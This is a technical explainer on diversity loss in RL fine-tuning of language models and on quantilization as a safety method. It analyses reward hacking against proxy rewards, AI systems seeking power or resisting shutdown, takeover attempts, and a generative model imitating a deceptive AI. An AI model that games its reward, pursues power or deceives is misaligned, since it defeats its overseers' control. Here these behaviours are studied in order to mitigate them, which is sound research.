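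Liu and colleagues had an AI judge rate the variety of each reasoning model's solutions to mathematics problems on a scale from 1 to 5. Models trained with GRPO scored 1.21, and those trained with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 1.15, both close to the minimum. The comparison doesn't include the starting model, however, so it can't show how much training reduced the variety.

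Another test is how often a model solves a problem at least once in several attempts. This rate should fall if training discards useful approaches. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allowed 16 attempts at each problem. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 21% of the problems before training, 29% after GRPO without a KL penalty, and 47% after GRPO with a penalty in the loss. Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that base models can overtake their reward-trained versions when both get enough attempts. These findings are compatible if training makes reliable methods more common but removes rare ones that occasionally solve a harder problem.

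### Causes in the target, the training and the raters

GX-Chen and colleagues trace the loss of variety to the target distribution, which at common settings concentrates on one mode, so that even a perfectly trained model would have little variety. Training can also make a model less varied than its target distribution.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one of two ways, with probabilities of 30% and 10%, and gives a wrong answer the other 60% of the time. Each correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the wrong one earns 0. Exact gradient ascent on the average reward raises each answer's logit (its log-probability before normalization) at a rate equal to its probability times the gap between its reward and the average. At first, the logit of the more common correct answer rises three times as fast as that of the rarer one, because the model already produces it three times as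 often. By the time the model is right 99% of the time, it gives the more common correct answer 24 times as often as the rarer one.

This calculation leaves out sampling noise and any KL penalty. A KL penalty would eventually restore the original three-to-one ratio, but it acts slowly when beta is low, and training may stop long before that happens.

*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* makes the related argument that many training methods let a single kind of rewarded event keep updating a network without limit. It proposes a different formula for the advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces an output. Under this formula, a fixed reward moves the model a fixed distance from its starting point. In tests on models more complex than a table of probabilities, the model didn't collapse, but it was unclear whether training converged.

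*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines the loss of variety at the level of individual words. Words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps" often begin a new line of reasoning, and a pretrained model frequently gives them a low but useful probability. During training with ordinary GRPO, the model gradually stopped sampling these words at low probability. GRPO penalizes every word in a wrong answer, including a "wait" that began another line of reasoning.

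A third cause applies only when the reward comes from human judgments. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters have a typicality bias, a preference for the more familiar of two equally good texts. They found evidence of it in a public dataset of rated answers, where people tended to favor the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability, even when both answers had the same correctness rating.

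The effect on the target follows from the formula for tilting. If the learned reward equals the true value v(x) plus a times ln p(x), where the positive number a measures the bias, the tilted distribution becomes

t(x) ∝ p(x)^(1 + a/beta) · exp(v(x)/beta)

The bias raises the base distribution to a power above 1, which makes common outputs even more common. If a and beta are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, and an answer that was three times as likely as an equally good alternative becomes nine times as likely. If beta is 0.01 instead, the exponent is 11, and the same answer becomes about 177,000 times as likely. Without the bias, equally good answers would keep the ratio they had in the base distribution, whatever the value of beta.

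Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The most typical reply to that request is a varied list. In creative writing, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly. The trained models could therefore still produce more varied text than they usually did, so at least part of the apparent loss was reversible.

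### Making good outputs equally likely

To correct the target itself, GX-Chen and colleagues developed Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer chooses a threshold above which an output counts as good. In each batch, MARA picks as its anchor z the good output with the highest base probability. It leaves rewards below the threshold alone and gives every good output x a new reward:

r′(x) = r(z) + beta · [ln p(z) − ln p(x)]

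When this reward enters the formula for tilting, p(x) cancels:

p(x) · exp(r′(x)/beta) = p(z) · exp(r(z)/beta)

The right-hand side is the same for every good output, so all of them have equal probability in the target. The adjustment can be small: if an answer has the same original reward as the anchor but a third of its base probability, its reward rises by only 0.11 at beta = 0.1.

When the task was to answer 1 or 2 at random, nearly all ordinary runs collapsed to one answer, but many MARA runs learned to give both with almost equal probability. These MARA runs also learned the required format and were as accurate as ordinary runs. On the WildChat task, MARA with a forward-KL penalty produced more functionally distinct answers than GRPO and earned a higher test reward, but it did not restore variety of meaning, which stayed at GRPO's level.

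GX-Chen and colleagues also tried MARA on drug discovery. In one task, it raised the number of unique molecules scoring above 0.80 from 6,569 to 6,834, but the number of structurally different groups fell from 67 to 59. MARA equalizes probability across individual good outputs rather than across modes, so a family with many good members receives more total probability than a family with few. In text, a proof method that a model can word in a thousand ways would receive a thousand times as much probability as one it can word in only one way.

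MARA also removes the protection that a low base probability gives against flawed outputs with high scores. In the five-output example, a threshold of 3 makes C, D and the harmful output E equally likely. At beta = 4, this gives E a probability of 15%, compared with 0.76% under ordinary tilting. MARA is therefore better suited to rewards that a program can verify than to rewards from a fallible model, unless the developer has another way to keep flawed outputs below the threshold.

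### Matching a distribution of rewards

In *GDPO*, Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim (2024) applied GFlowNets to a fixed dataset of human preferences. They compared their method with seven baselines, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They fine-tuned models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, used GPT-4 to compare the models' dialogue with reference answers, and measured diversity by the average distance in meaning between samples.

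| Method and sampling temperature | Win rate against reference answers | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1.0 | 51.8% | 35.3 |
| DPO, 1.2 | 46.7% | 42.8 |
| DPO, 1.5 | 20.6% | 50.8 |
| GDPO, 1.0 | 43.7% | 69.0 |

Temperature here is a setting separate from beta, and a higher temperature makes the model's word choices more random. Raising it did not produce as much diversity as GDPO, and at 1.5 it ruined the quality of DPO's answers. GDPO's win rate was less certain, with a standard error of 9 points, and it did poorly on summarization, where Kwon and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than variety.

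FlowRL, from Zhu and colleagues, applied this approach to reasoning models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with FlowRL averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO, though PPO did better on two of the six. GPT-4o-mini rated the diversity of solutions to AIME problems at 2.28 for FlowRL, 1.31 for PPO and 1.23 for GRPO. On one geometry problem, the model trained with GRPO applied the same inequality three times and got stuck, while the one trained with FlowRL tried setting two sides equal and reached the answer.

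It is less clear that a broader target explains these results. FlowRL divides log-probabilities by the answer's length, because long answers otherwise cause unstable updates. With an inverse temperature of 15, its loss for an answer x of L tokens is, apart from a sampling weight,

(ln Z + (1/L) · ln [s(x)/p(x)] − 15 · r(x))²

Setting FlowRL's loss to zero gives s(x) = p(x) · exp(L · [15 · r(x) − ln Z]). If all answers have 1,000 tokens, this is a tilted distribution with a temperature of 1/15,000, so almost any difference in reward is decisive. Correct answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model, just as they do under ordinary training with a KL penalty. FlowRL's extra variety must therefore come mainly from the training process, such as how far a short run moves the model from its starting point.

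An experiment by Liu and colleagues also casts doubt on the original explanation. FlowRL trains a small extra network to estimate ln Z for each prompt. When they replaced this network's output with random noise, average accuracy went from 35.6% to 36.2%. This fits the theory of the trajectory-balance loss, in which Z drops out of the average on-policy update.

The learned estimate also made training unstable. In one run, 55 of 421 updates had gradients more than a million in size. Liu and colleagues' GFlowRL instead estimates ln Z by averaging over the group of answers that the model has already generated for a prompt. It also clips the mismatch between the model and the target, so that a few unusual answers can't dominate an update. Their results for a 7-billion-parameter model separate these changes:

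| Method | Average mathematics accuracy | Diversity score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 32.0% | 1.15 |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 1.21 |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 2.64 |
| FlowRL with random noise for ln Z | 36.2% | not reported |
| GFlowRL without clipping | 37.0% | not reported |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 3.93 |

Clipping accounts for 3.9 points of GFlowRL's 5.3-point lead over FlowRL, so most of the gain in accuracy comes from stability rather than a better match to the reward distribution. The same method worked on a model with 235 billion parameters, on which FlowRL failed to converge. That model averaged 83.4% after 30 training steps with GFlowRL, compared with 82.4% after 100 steps with GRPO and 81.3% before training.

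With rewards of 0 and 1, the ideal Z depends only on the temperature and on how often the base model solves the prompt. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) keeps the network that GFlowRL discards and adapts its learned Z to estimate accuracy during training. It uses this estimate to choose which prompts to practice and which old answers to replay. Noise could not provide this estimate, even if it works equally well in FlowRL's loss.

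### The objection that FlowRL still minimizes reverse KL

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that FlowRL is still prone to mode-seeking because it minimizes the reverse KL. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the reverse KL because they can sample from the model but not from the target. If the model is flexible enough, the forward and reverse KL have the same optimum, so the objection doesn't apply there. It is stronger during training, when a model may stop sampling a mode and so lose it.

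Li and colleagues' alternative, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), gives each answer in a sampled group a target share proportional to exp(reward/temperature). It calculates the model's share from the answer's average log-probability per token, and penalizes the difference between the two shares with a matching term added to the usual GRPO loss. Unlike FlowRL's target, DMPO's leaves out the base distribution, so the matching term pushes two equally rewarded answers of the same length toward equal probability.

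Li and colleagues derive DMPO as an approximation to forward KL, but they use the squared difference between the shares for stability. The squared difference lacks the very large penalty that forward KL imposes when a model almost never produces a good answer. DMPO also can't recover a mode that is missing from the group.

DMPO was tested on problems such as finding a short route through many cities, where valid solutions are plentiful but good ones are rare. The quality ratio compares each solution with one from a standard solver and counts invalid solutions as zero. On problems presented as images, DMPO reached 43.1%, compared with 38.9% for FlowRL and 38.4% for GRPO. On mathematics, it averaged 44.5%, compared with 42.5% for GRPO and 40.2% for FlowRL. GRPO's lead over FlowRL in mathematics reverses the order that Zhu and colleagues found with a different model and different training data,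 so neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere.

These figures measure the quality of solutions, and only indirectly their variety. The matching term alone scored 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO, and the full method had lower entropy than GRPO during training. Li and colleagues interpret the low entropy as confident execution of varied strategies, but they don't count the strategies. Their results are stronger evidence that DMPO finds better solutions than that it preserves many different ones.

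### When more randomness doesn't help

The simplest way to resist collapse is to add an entropy bonus, but in Huang and colleagues' experiments this made performance collapse faster than under plain GRPO. The bonus made the model sample irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine" more often during mathematical reasoning, and it failed to preserve useful ones such as "wait". *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also reports that training with an entropy term and no base distribution works poorly when the model learns from its own new samples.

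Huang and colleagues protect selected rare words from losing probability during training. Their method makes a filtered copy of the model's distribution by discarding words with less than 2% of the top word's probability. It then adds a forward-KL penalty for diverging from this copy, but only where a sampled word is rare, has survived the filter and belongs to an answer that scored below its group's average. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 60.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.7 points above the best earlier method. Training a larger model this way remained stable for 3,000 steps.

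A general forward-KL penalty gave a less favorable result. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with either a forward-KL or a reverse-KL penalty toward the base model. When they used the K3 estimate of the divergence, reverse KL did better on five of six benchmarks over 16 attempts. The reverse-KL model solved 32% of the 2024 AIME problems and the forward-KL model solved 22%, but on the 2025 AIME the forward-KL model did better, solving 19% compared with 12%. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

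This result concerns a penalty for diverging from the base model, so it doesn't test DMPO's attempt to match a reward distribution by forward KL, and it comes from one small model. It still counts against the idea that more entropy is always better, especially because success over 16 attempts should rise with useful variety. For a 30-billion-parameter model, however, Yao and colleagues' own method ended with higher entropy and better results than the usual penalties.

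### Whether variety is worth having

All of these remedies assume that variety is worth preserving, which researchers dispute. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* gives a Bayesian reading of RLHF that treats the language model as a distribution over texts. On this view, a model that writes only the highest-scoring text has failed, even if the scores are perfect, because it no longer represents the range of acceptable texts.

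Critics reply that if an output is truly best, the model should give it. Someone who asks for the shortest path through a maze gains nothing from a random choice among several short paths. If a user wants ten different suggestions, the developer can reward a set of ten for being varied, or reward each new attempt for succeeding where earlier ones failed. Keeping the model close to web text is an indirect way to get this variety. The critics still find the KL penalty useful in practice because it keeps a model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

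Part of the disagreement is about what a language model is for. The critics have in mind systems that act in the world and so have to choose. A model that predicts text, or reports what people know and believe, would become less accurate if it replaced a range of possibilities with one.

The defenders also point out that nobody has a perfect reward. If the reward is only evidence about what people want, then the base distribution is further evidence, because it comes from a large body of human writing, and a developer shouldn't let the reward override it completely. This is a strong reason to keep the base distribution in the target, but a weaker reason to draw answers at random. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that answer A is better than answer B. A model that always gives A has a 60% chance of giving the better answer, while a model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40%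 of the time has only a 52% chance.

Giving different users different answers helps when the same uncertain judgment affects many people. If B is actually better, the first model gives every user the worse answer, while the second gives it to 60% of them. Variety also helps when a person can see both answers and choose. In both cases the benefit depends on the whole set of answers, so a reward that scores each answer separately doesn't capture it.

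The spread of a tilted distribution depends on the base probabilities, the scores and a temperature that the developer sets, so it does not directly measure uncertainty. Two outputs with the same base probability and score get the same probability, even if the reward model's score for one is based on good evidence and its score for the other is a guess.

A similar argument starts from differences among people. Kwon and colleagues note that a lack of diversity may leave some demographic groups under-represented in a model's responses. If 60% of users prefer one style and 40% another, a model that always uses the first never gives the minority the style they prefer. Choosing between the styles at random in the same proportions serves both groups some of the time, but satisfies only 52% of users on average. A model that can identify which style each user wants could satisfy everyone, if training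 has not removed the less common style.

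## Quantilizing and its guarantee

Keeping a system's outputs varied can also limit the damage from a bad proxy reward. If no output can become much more probable than it was under the base distribution, a flawed output that was very rare stays fairly rare, even if it has the highest proxy reward. Quantilizing works this way, and its guarantee holds even if no one knows which outputs are flawed.

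### The exact rule

A q-quantilizer draws from the top fraction q of the base distribution's mass, ranked by proxy reward. Let P(r > M) be the base probability that an output's reward is above M. The threshold M is the smallest number for which P(r > M) is at most q, and the rule is then:

- s(x) = p(x)/q if r(x) > M
- s(x) = (p(x)/q) · [q − P(r > M)] / P(r = M) if r(x) = M
- s(x) = 0 if r(x) < M

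The middle line handles ties by dividing the probability left over after the outputs above the threshold among the outputs at the threshold, in proportion to their base probabilities. Turner (2022) defines the rule this way in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. Carey instead follows Taylor in ordering tied outputs arbitrarily, so that the boundary splits only one of them.

Ties are common when a program marks answers as right or wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time and q is 0.1. If tied answers share the probability in proportion to their original probabilities, the quantilizer keeps every correct answer and makes each one 3.3 times as likely as before. If ties are broken by an arbitrary order, it keeps only the correct answers that come first, which hold a third of the correct probability, and makes them ten times as likely. If the model solves the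 problem only 5% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer gives a correct answer half of the time under either convention.

### The bound on hidden cost

The hidden cost c(x) of an output is its proxy reward minus its true value, or how much the proxy overrates it. Assume for now that this is never negative. The outputs at or above the threshold have a mass of at least q, so the fraction in the middle line of the rule is at most 1. Every output therefore satisfies

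s(x) ≤ p(x)/q

This is the quantilizer's density-ratio cap. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all outputs gives the guarantee:

Σ s(x) c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(x) c(x)

A q-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. MIRI gives the examples of a 0.1-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most 100 times. The proof uses no information about which actions have hidden costs or how those costs relate to the reward.

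The same argument bounds the probability of any event. If human demonstrators cause a certain accident once in a million tasks, a 0.01-quantilizer based on their behavior causes it at most once in 10,000. If they cause it once in a hundred tasks, the bound would allow the quantilizer to cause it every time.

True value is proxy reward minus hidden cost, so the bound also sets a floor under the quantilizer's real performance:

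average true value ≥ average proxy reward − k/q

Here k is the expected hidden cost of one draw from the base distribution. Lowering q raises the average proxy reward but also raises k/q. In the earlier five-output example, where k is 0.1, the floor is 1.66 at q = 1, 2.78 at q = 0.2, 2.56 at q = 0.1 and −5.4 at q = 0.01. The best setting, 0.2, keeps exactly the outputs C, D and E. If k were 1, the best setting would be q = 1, which is plain imitation. *When to use quantilization* concludes more generally that quantilizing beats imitation only if some fairly common actions score much better than the average action.

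### Why no other rule guarantees more

Taylor also proved that no other rule has a better guarantee of this kind. In the proof, an adversary sees the selection rule and then assigns the hidden costs, restricted only in that they must average k under the base distribution.

The adversary puts the entire cost on the output x* whose probability the rule has multiplied by the largest factor, R = s(x*)/p(x*). Setting c(x*) = k/p(x*) keeps the base average at k and makes the rule's expected cost s(x*) · k/p(x*), or R · k. No other choice of costs makes the expected cost higher, because the rule multiplies no output's probability by more than R. For a given k, the worst-case cost therefore depends only on R.

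For a given R, the rule that gives the most proxy reward raises the highest-scoring output to R times its base probability, then does the same for the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This rule is a quantilizer with q = 1/R.

In the five-output example, tilting at beta = 4 makes the flawed output E 7.6 times as likely as before and gives an average proxy reward of 2.02. A quantilizer with the same cap has q = 0.131. It picks E as often, so the expected harm is the same, but its average reward is 3.43. Tilting has the lower average because it leaves 40% of the probability on A, the lowest-scoring output. Tilting is still the optimal rule for a developer who wants to limit the average log ratio instead of the largest ratio.

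The adversary argument is strongest against rules that choose a single action. According to Carey, the published methods for combining imitation with reward were all variations on a weighted sum of the two. A system that picks the action with the highest sum still chooses a single action. If actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, any single action has a base probability of zero, so the adversary can make the loss arbitrarily large. This criticism doesn't apply to ordinary training with a KL penalty. Its optimum, the tilted distribution, multiplies each base probability by a factor that is finite when rewards are bounded, although the factor can be very large at low temperatures.

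### Best-of-n sampling as an approximate quantilizer

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the base distribution p and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. An output x can be returned only if it is among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n · p(x). Best-of-n sampling therefore has a density-ratio cap of n, the same as a 1/n-quantilizer, and its expected hidden cost is at most n times that of the base distribution.

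The 1/n-quantilizer and best-of-n sampling distribute probability differently. With outputs ranked from best to worst, let u be the share of base probability ranked above a given output. When each output has very little base probability, the 1/n-quantilizer multiplies that probability by n if u is below 1/n, and by zero otherwise. Best-of-n sampling multiplies it by n(1 − u)^(n−1), which starts at n and falls gradually as u increases. With n = 10, best-of-n sampling returns an output from outside the top tenth 35% of the time.

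| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizing, q = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 3.56 |
| Best of 10 | 0.1% | 10.6% | 49.1% | 39.1% | 1% | 3.35 |

Best-of-10 sampling carries almost the same risk of choosing E as the 0.1-quantilizer but earns less reward, as Taylor's result implies. Drawing N outputs and picking one at random from the best k approximates a quantilizer more closely. A batch contains N · p(x) copies of an output x on average, and each copy has at most a 1/k chance of being picked, so the probability of choosing x is capped at N/k times p(x). Drawing 1,000 outputs and picking from the best 100 has the same cap as best-of-10 sampling and comes very close to a 0.1-quantilizer, but it takes 100 times as many draws.

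A larger n loosens the cap and gives the proxy's errors more influence. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that performance can degrade when n is large. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that selection increasingly favors candidates with over-optimistic scores as n grows.

### When the proxy can also underrate an output

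The guarantee assumes that hidden cost is never negative, so the proxy may overrate an output but never underrate it. The proof needs this limit on how much better an output can be than its score suggests. One reply to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post about building quantilizers from language models, mistakenly states that hidden costs need an upper limit. A rare output can have any cost, provided the average cost under the base distribution stays at k.

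Carey works out what happens when this limit changes, using the implicit reward introduced earlier. This reward, also called hidden value, is the negative of hidden cost. Carey requires the demonstrations to have an average hidden value of at least −k, reasoning that a teacher may leave something out of the reward but must then demonstrate it properly.

If hidden value can be positive but never exceeds b, the quantilizer's floor becomes

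average proxy reward − k/q − b(1 − q)/q

The extra term appears because small hidden gains in most demonstrations can offset large losses in the rest. Suppose k is 0 and b is 1. Nine tenths of the demonstrations could have a hidden value of +1 and the remaining tenth −9, for an average of zero. If that tenth has the highest proxy rewards, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses only from it and loses 9 every time. The quantilizer's guarantee is still the best available.

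This changes if hidden losses can't exceed some amount L but hidden gains have no limit. Maximizing then guarantees the highest proxy reward minus L, while imitation guarantees the average proxy reward of the demonstrations minus k. Carey's proof shows that no strategy can guarantee more than the larger of these two figures, which supports Carey's conclusion that quantilizing has no advantage here. The theorem as stated, that no strategy can guarantee more than either figure, is too strong because maximizing can guarantee more than imitation.

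In the five-output example, suppose L is 5 and k is 0.1. Maximizing guarantees 10 − 5 = 5, and imitation guarantees 1.66. An adversary can give C, D and E a hidden value of −5 each and A and B a hidden value of 1.125 each; these values average −0.1 over the demonstrations. The 0.1-quantilizer chooses only C, D and E, so it loses the full 5, but its expected reward before that loss is 3.56, compared with 10 for maximizing. Its true performance is therefore 3.56 − 5 = −1.44.

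If hidden value has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee. Any other strategy makes at least one action more common and another less common than in the demonstrations. The adversary can assign a huge loss to the first and a huge gain to the second, in amounts that cancel out over the demonstrations. For example, technicians might routinely make a safety check that prevents explosions but slows the job and earns no proxy reward. A quantilizer that filters out the slower jobs would filter out the check too.

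| Limits on hidden value | Guarantee for imitation | Guarantee for quantilizing | Guarantee for maximizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | Average reward of demonstrations − k | Average reward of top fraction − k/q (the best available) | None if the chosen action has zero base probability |
| Never below −L | Average reward of demonstrations − k | No higher than the better of the other two | Highest reward − L |
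| No limit | Average reward of demonstrations − k | None | None |

*When to use quantilization* argues that the last row best fits a fully general autonomous system, because its actions could have enormous consequences, good or bad. For a narrower task, the first row may be reasonable if the designers put everything important into either the reward or the demonstrations, the system doesn't make very large, unseen benefits less frequent, and doing somewhat better than a human is enough. The essay leaves open whether any important task meets these conditions.

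### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that differed from the true one.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Demonstrations | What the maximizing agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, in which a car sits between two hills | Distance to the right | −1 for each time step | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish |
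| Hopper, a simulated hopping robot | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance traveled | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the human demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy. The methods description gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5 for q, but the results figure shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. Since q = 0.01 also appears in the discussion of the results, Carey probably used the values in the figure.

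In all three tasks, the maximizing agent got a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers outperformed it. In Hopper, the quantilizer clearly outperformed the imitator at q = 0.01, but higher values of q brought little improvement. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

This pattern does not match the theory's prediction. Of the tasks, only Video Pinball has an upper limit on hidden value, since the penalty for trapping the ball can never be positive, so the guarantee applies only there. Yet lowering q in that task produced no clear trend, even in the proxy reward. Carey points out that the quantilizer sees only a sample from the base distribution and that the network reproduces the selected demonstrations imperfectly.

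The number of demonstrations may explain part of the difference. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer had about 38 demonstrations to learn from in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. Hopper's proxy also helped, because leaning forward correlated with better performance among the human players, so selecting for lean also selected for skill. The maximizing agent leaned much further than any human player had, and at that point the correlation no longer held. The experiments support the general idea of staying close to the demonstrations, but they don't show that the guarantee predicts when quantilizing will beat imitation.

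### Finding a base distribution to trust

A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is safe even for someone who can't tell which one is rotten. It then asks where a trusted distribution would come from.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests using a language model trained on human text as the base distribution, with a prompt that asks for the plan of a good and capable person. Nobody then has to write the distribution down, but the cap applies to the model's probabilities, not real people's. If the model makes a dangerous plan five times as likely as a real person would, the bound relative to real people is five times looser. A low q also selects outputs that are unusual for the model. In the post's worst case, the selected text reads like an exceptional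 biologist's plan but actually imitates a deceptive AI posing as one.

Such problems would be hard to rule out by testing. To keep accidents below one in 1,000 tasks at q = 0.01, the base rate must be below one in 100,000. Confirming that directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 demonstrations without an accident.

One respondent to the post accepts that quantilizing can't make a language model safer than it already is, but thinks the relevant comparison is with maximizing. They consider quantilizing useful when the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't need very strong selection. They also think the safety of the training distribution is a more important problem than the safety lost through selection.

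### Costs that selection makes worse

For some proxies, no choice of q works well. Suppose every plan with a high proxy reward does something harmful to get it, such as a factory schedule that meets its targets only by skipping maintenance. If these plans make up a tenth of the base distribution and the rest are harmless, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses a harmful plan every time. Its expected harm is exactly ten times that of the base distribution, so the guarantee holds but gives little protection. A small q can also fail with a better proxy, if most high-scoring plans are harmless but the very highest-scoring ones are not. A large q makes those plans less likely to be chosen but lets in many mediocre ones.

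The usual reply is that the proxy in the first case is terrible and would lead to bad choices in any system that selected on it. Another approach is to choose a task on which safe plans can score well. For example, a robot in a workshop that already has the wire and tools could be given a reward that stops increasing after one paperclip. Many ordinary plans would then earn the maximum reward, and a quantilizer could pick among them at random.

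The guarantee also applies to one choice at a time. If the harms of separate choices add up, the expected total is still at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution. Harms that depend on a combination of choices can grow by more than this factor. Suppose one system controls an alarm and another controls a valve, and an accident happens only if the alarm is off while the valve is open. If each of these events has a 1% chance under the base distribution and the systems choose independently, the probability of an accident is one in 10,000. Two 0.1-quantilizers could raise each chance to 10% and the probability of an accident to one in 100, a hundredfold increase. MIRI notes that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* adapts the method to whole policies for a series of decisions.

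### Quantilizers and the pursuit of power

Many researchers worry that an AI system would acquire resources or resist being switched off because doing so helps with almost any goal. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would be less likely to do this if such plans are highly unusual under its base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that limiting how hard a system optimizes is not enough in itself to prevent this behavior.

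Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man, in which the player can either die at once or survive and then reach a cherry or an apple. A utility function gives each of the three outcomes a different value, and these values can be assigned in six ways. If the base distribution is uniform and q is 0.5, the quantilizer picks the most valuable outcome with probability 2/3 and the next with probability 1/3. Survival is therefore likelier than death in four of the six assignments, all except the two that give death the highest value.

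The general theorem compares a small set of options with a larger set that contains n copies of it. For any utility function, at least n times as many ways of reassigning its values among the options make the quantilizer favor the larger set as make it favor the smaller one. Gaining power usually leads to more options, so a quantilizer favors gaining power under most goals. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same result for maximizers, for systems that pick at random among all sufficiently good options, and for several other rules.

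The theorem for quantilizers assumes a uniform base distribution, so it doesn't cover a quantilizer based on human behavior. If people would attempt a takeover in one of every million tasks, a 0.01-quantilizer based on their behavior would attempt one in at most one of every 10,000 tasks, whatever its goal. This protection comes from the base distribution and would disappear if a developer replaced that distribution with a uniform choice over all possible plans. Turner and Tadepalli also caution that their results don't prove that anyone will build a power-seeking system.

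Similar reasoning applies to a quantilizer that builds other systems. *Embedded Agency* points out that it has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers too. MIRI answers that handing a task to a maximizer is not necessarily a good way to quantilize, and that a quantilizer is unlikely to do so if the base distribution gives that action very low probability. This may hold for many tasks, but it is less convincing for programming, where people write optimizing software every day.

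### The price in performance

The density-ratio cap limits good outputs as much as bad ones. If a human expert would solve a hard problem once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer would solve it at most once in 10,000. To succeed half of the time, it would need a q of 0.000002 or less, and the bound on hidden cost would then be at least 500,000 times the base level. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing a model makes it more dangerous to about the same extent that it makes it more capable.

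The post also objects that sampling from the top thousandth takes about 1,000 draws for each output, and argues that this computation would be better used to train a larger model. A reply suggests training a second model on the selected outputs, so that the developer does the selection only once. The second model would have to reproduce the selected distribution closely, because the original cap doesn't limit its errors.

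Taylor proposed what MIRI calls targeted-impact quantilization to get more of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional increase in cost. It requires the system to have a low impact only within a restricted domain. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* finds it unclear how this changes the resulting algorithm and asks for an explanation.

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue that quantilizing restricts an agent's planning and execution uniformly, which significantly reduces performance. They don't expect the safety benefit to justify that loss. They are more hopeful about training that rewards an agent for planning only a limited distance ahead, combined with feedback from an overseer who approves or rejects its steps. Their assessment is a judgement rather than a measured result, since they also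 note that most of the methods in this group have not been tried in frontier systems.

How much performance a quantilizer gives up for its guarantee depends on the base distribution. The loss is severe when the base model almost never succeeds, as in the example of the hard problem. If the base model already succeeds in one attempt out of five, a 0.2-quantilizer with an accurate reward can succeed every time, and the bound on hidden cost is only five times the base level.

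## How each objective exploits errors in the reward

### Why high scores contain more error

A proxy reward that is right on average can still mislead a system that selects outputs by their scores, because high-scoring outputs tend to be ones whose scores are too high. Suppose an output's proxy reward is its true value plus an independent error, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base distribution. The average error of a random output is 0. The highest-scoring of 100 random outputs has an average score of 3.55, and half of that is error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 instead, the highest score averages 5.61, of which 4.49 is error.

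*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid is typically more than the item is worth.

Selection still helps in this example, because the chosen output is better than average. It does harm when errors grow faster than true value among the highest scores. This is plausible for a learned reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such a model has to generalize from limited and possibly biased comparisons. Its training data may contain few outputs like the rare ones that strong selection finds. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that true reward eventually fell as they optimized harder against a learned proxy.

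### The cost of making a rare output common

A KL penalty and a density-ratio cap both keep a model near the base distribution, but they treat a rare, overrated output very differently. Raising one output from a base probability p to a new probability a, while scaling down all the others equally, produces a KL divergence of

a ln (a/p) + (1 − a) ln [(1 − a)/(1 − p)]

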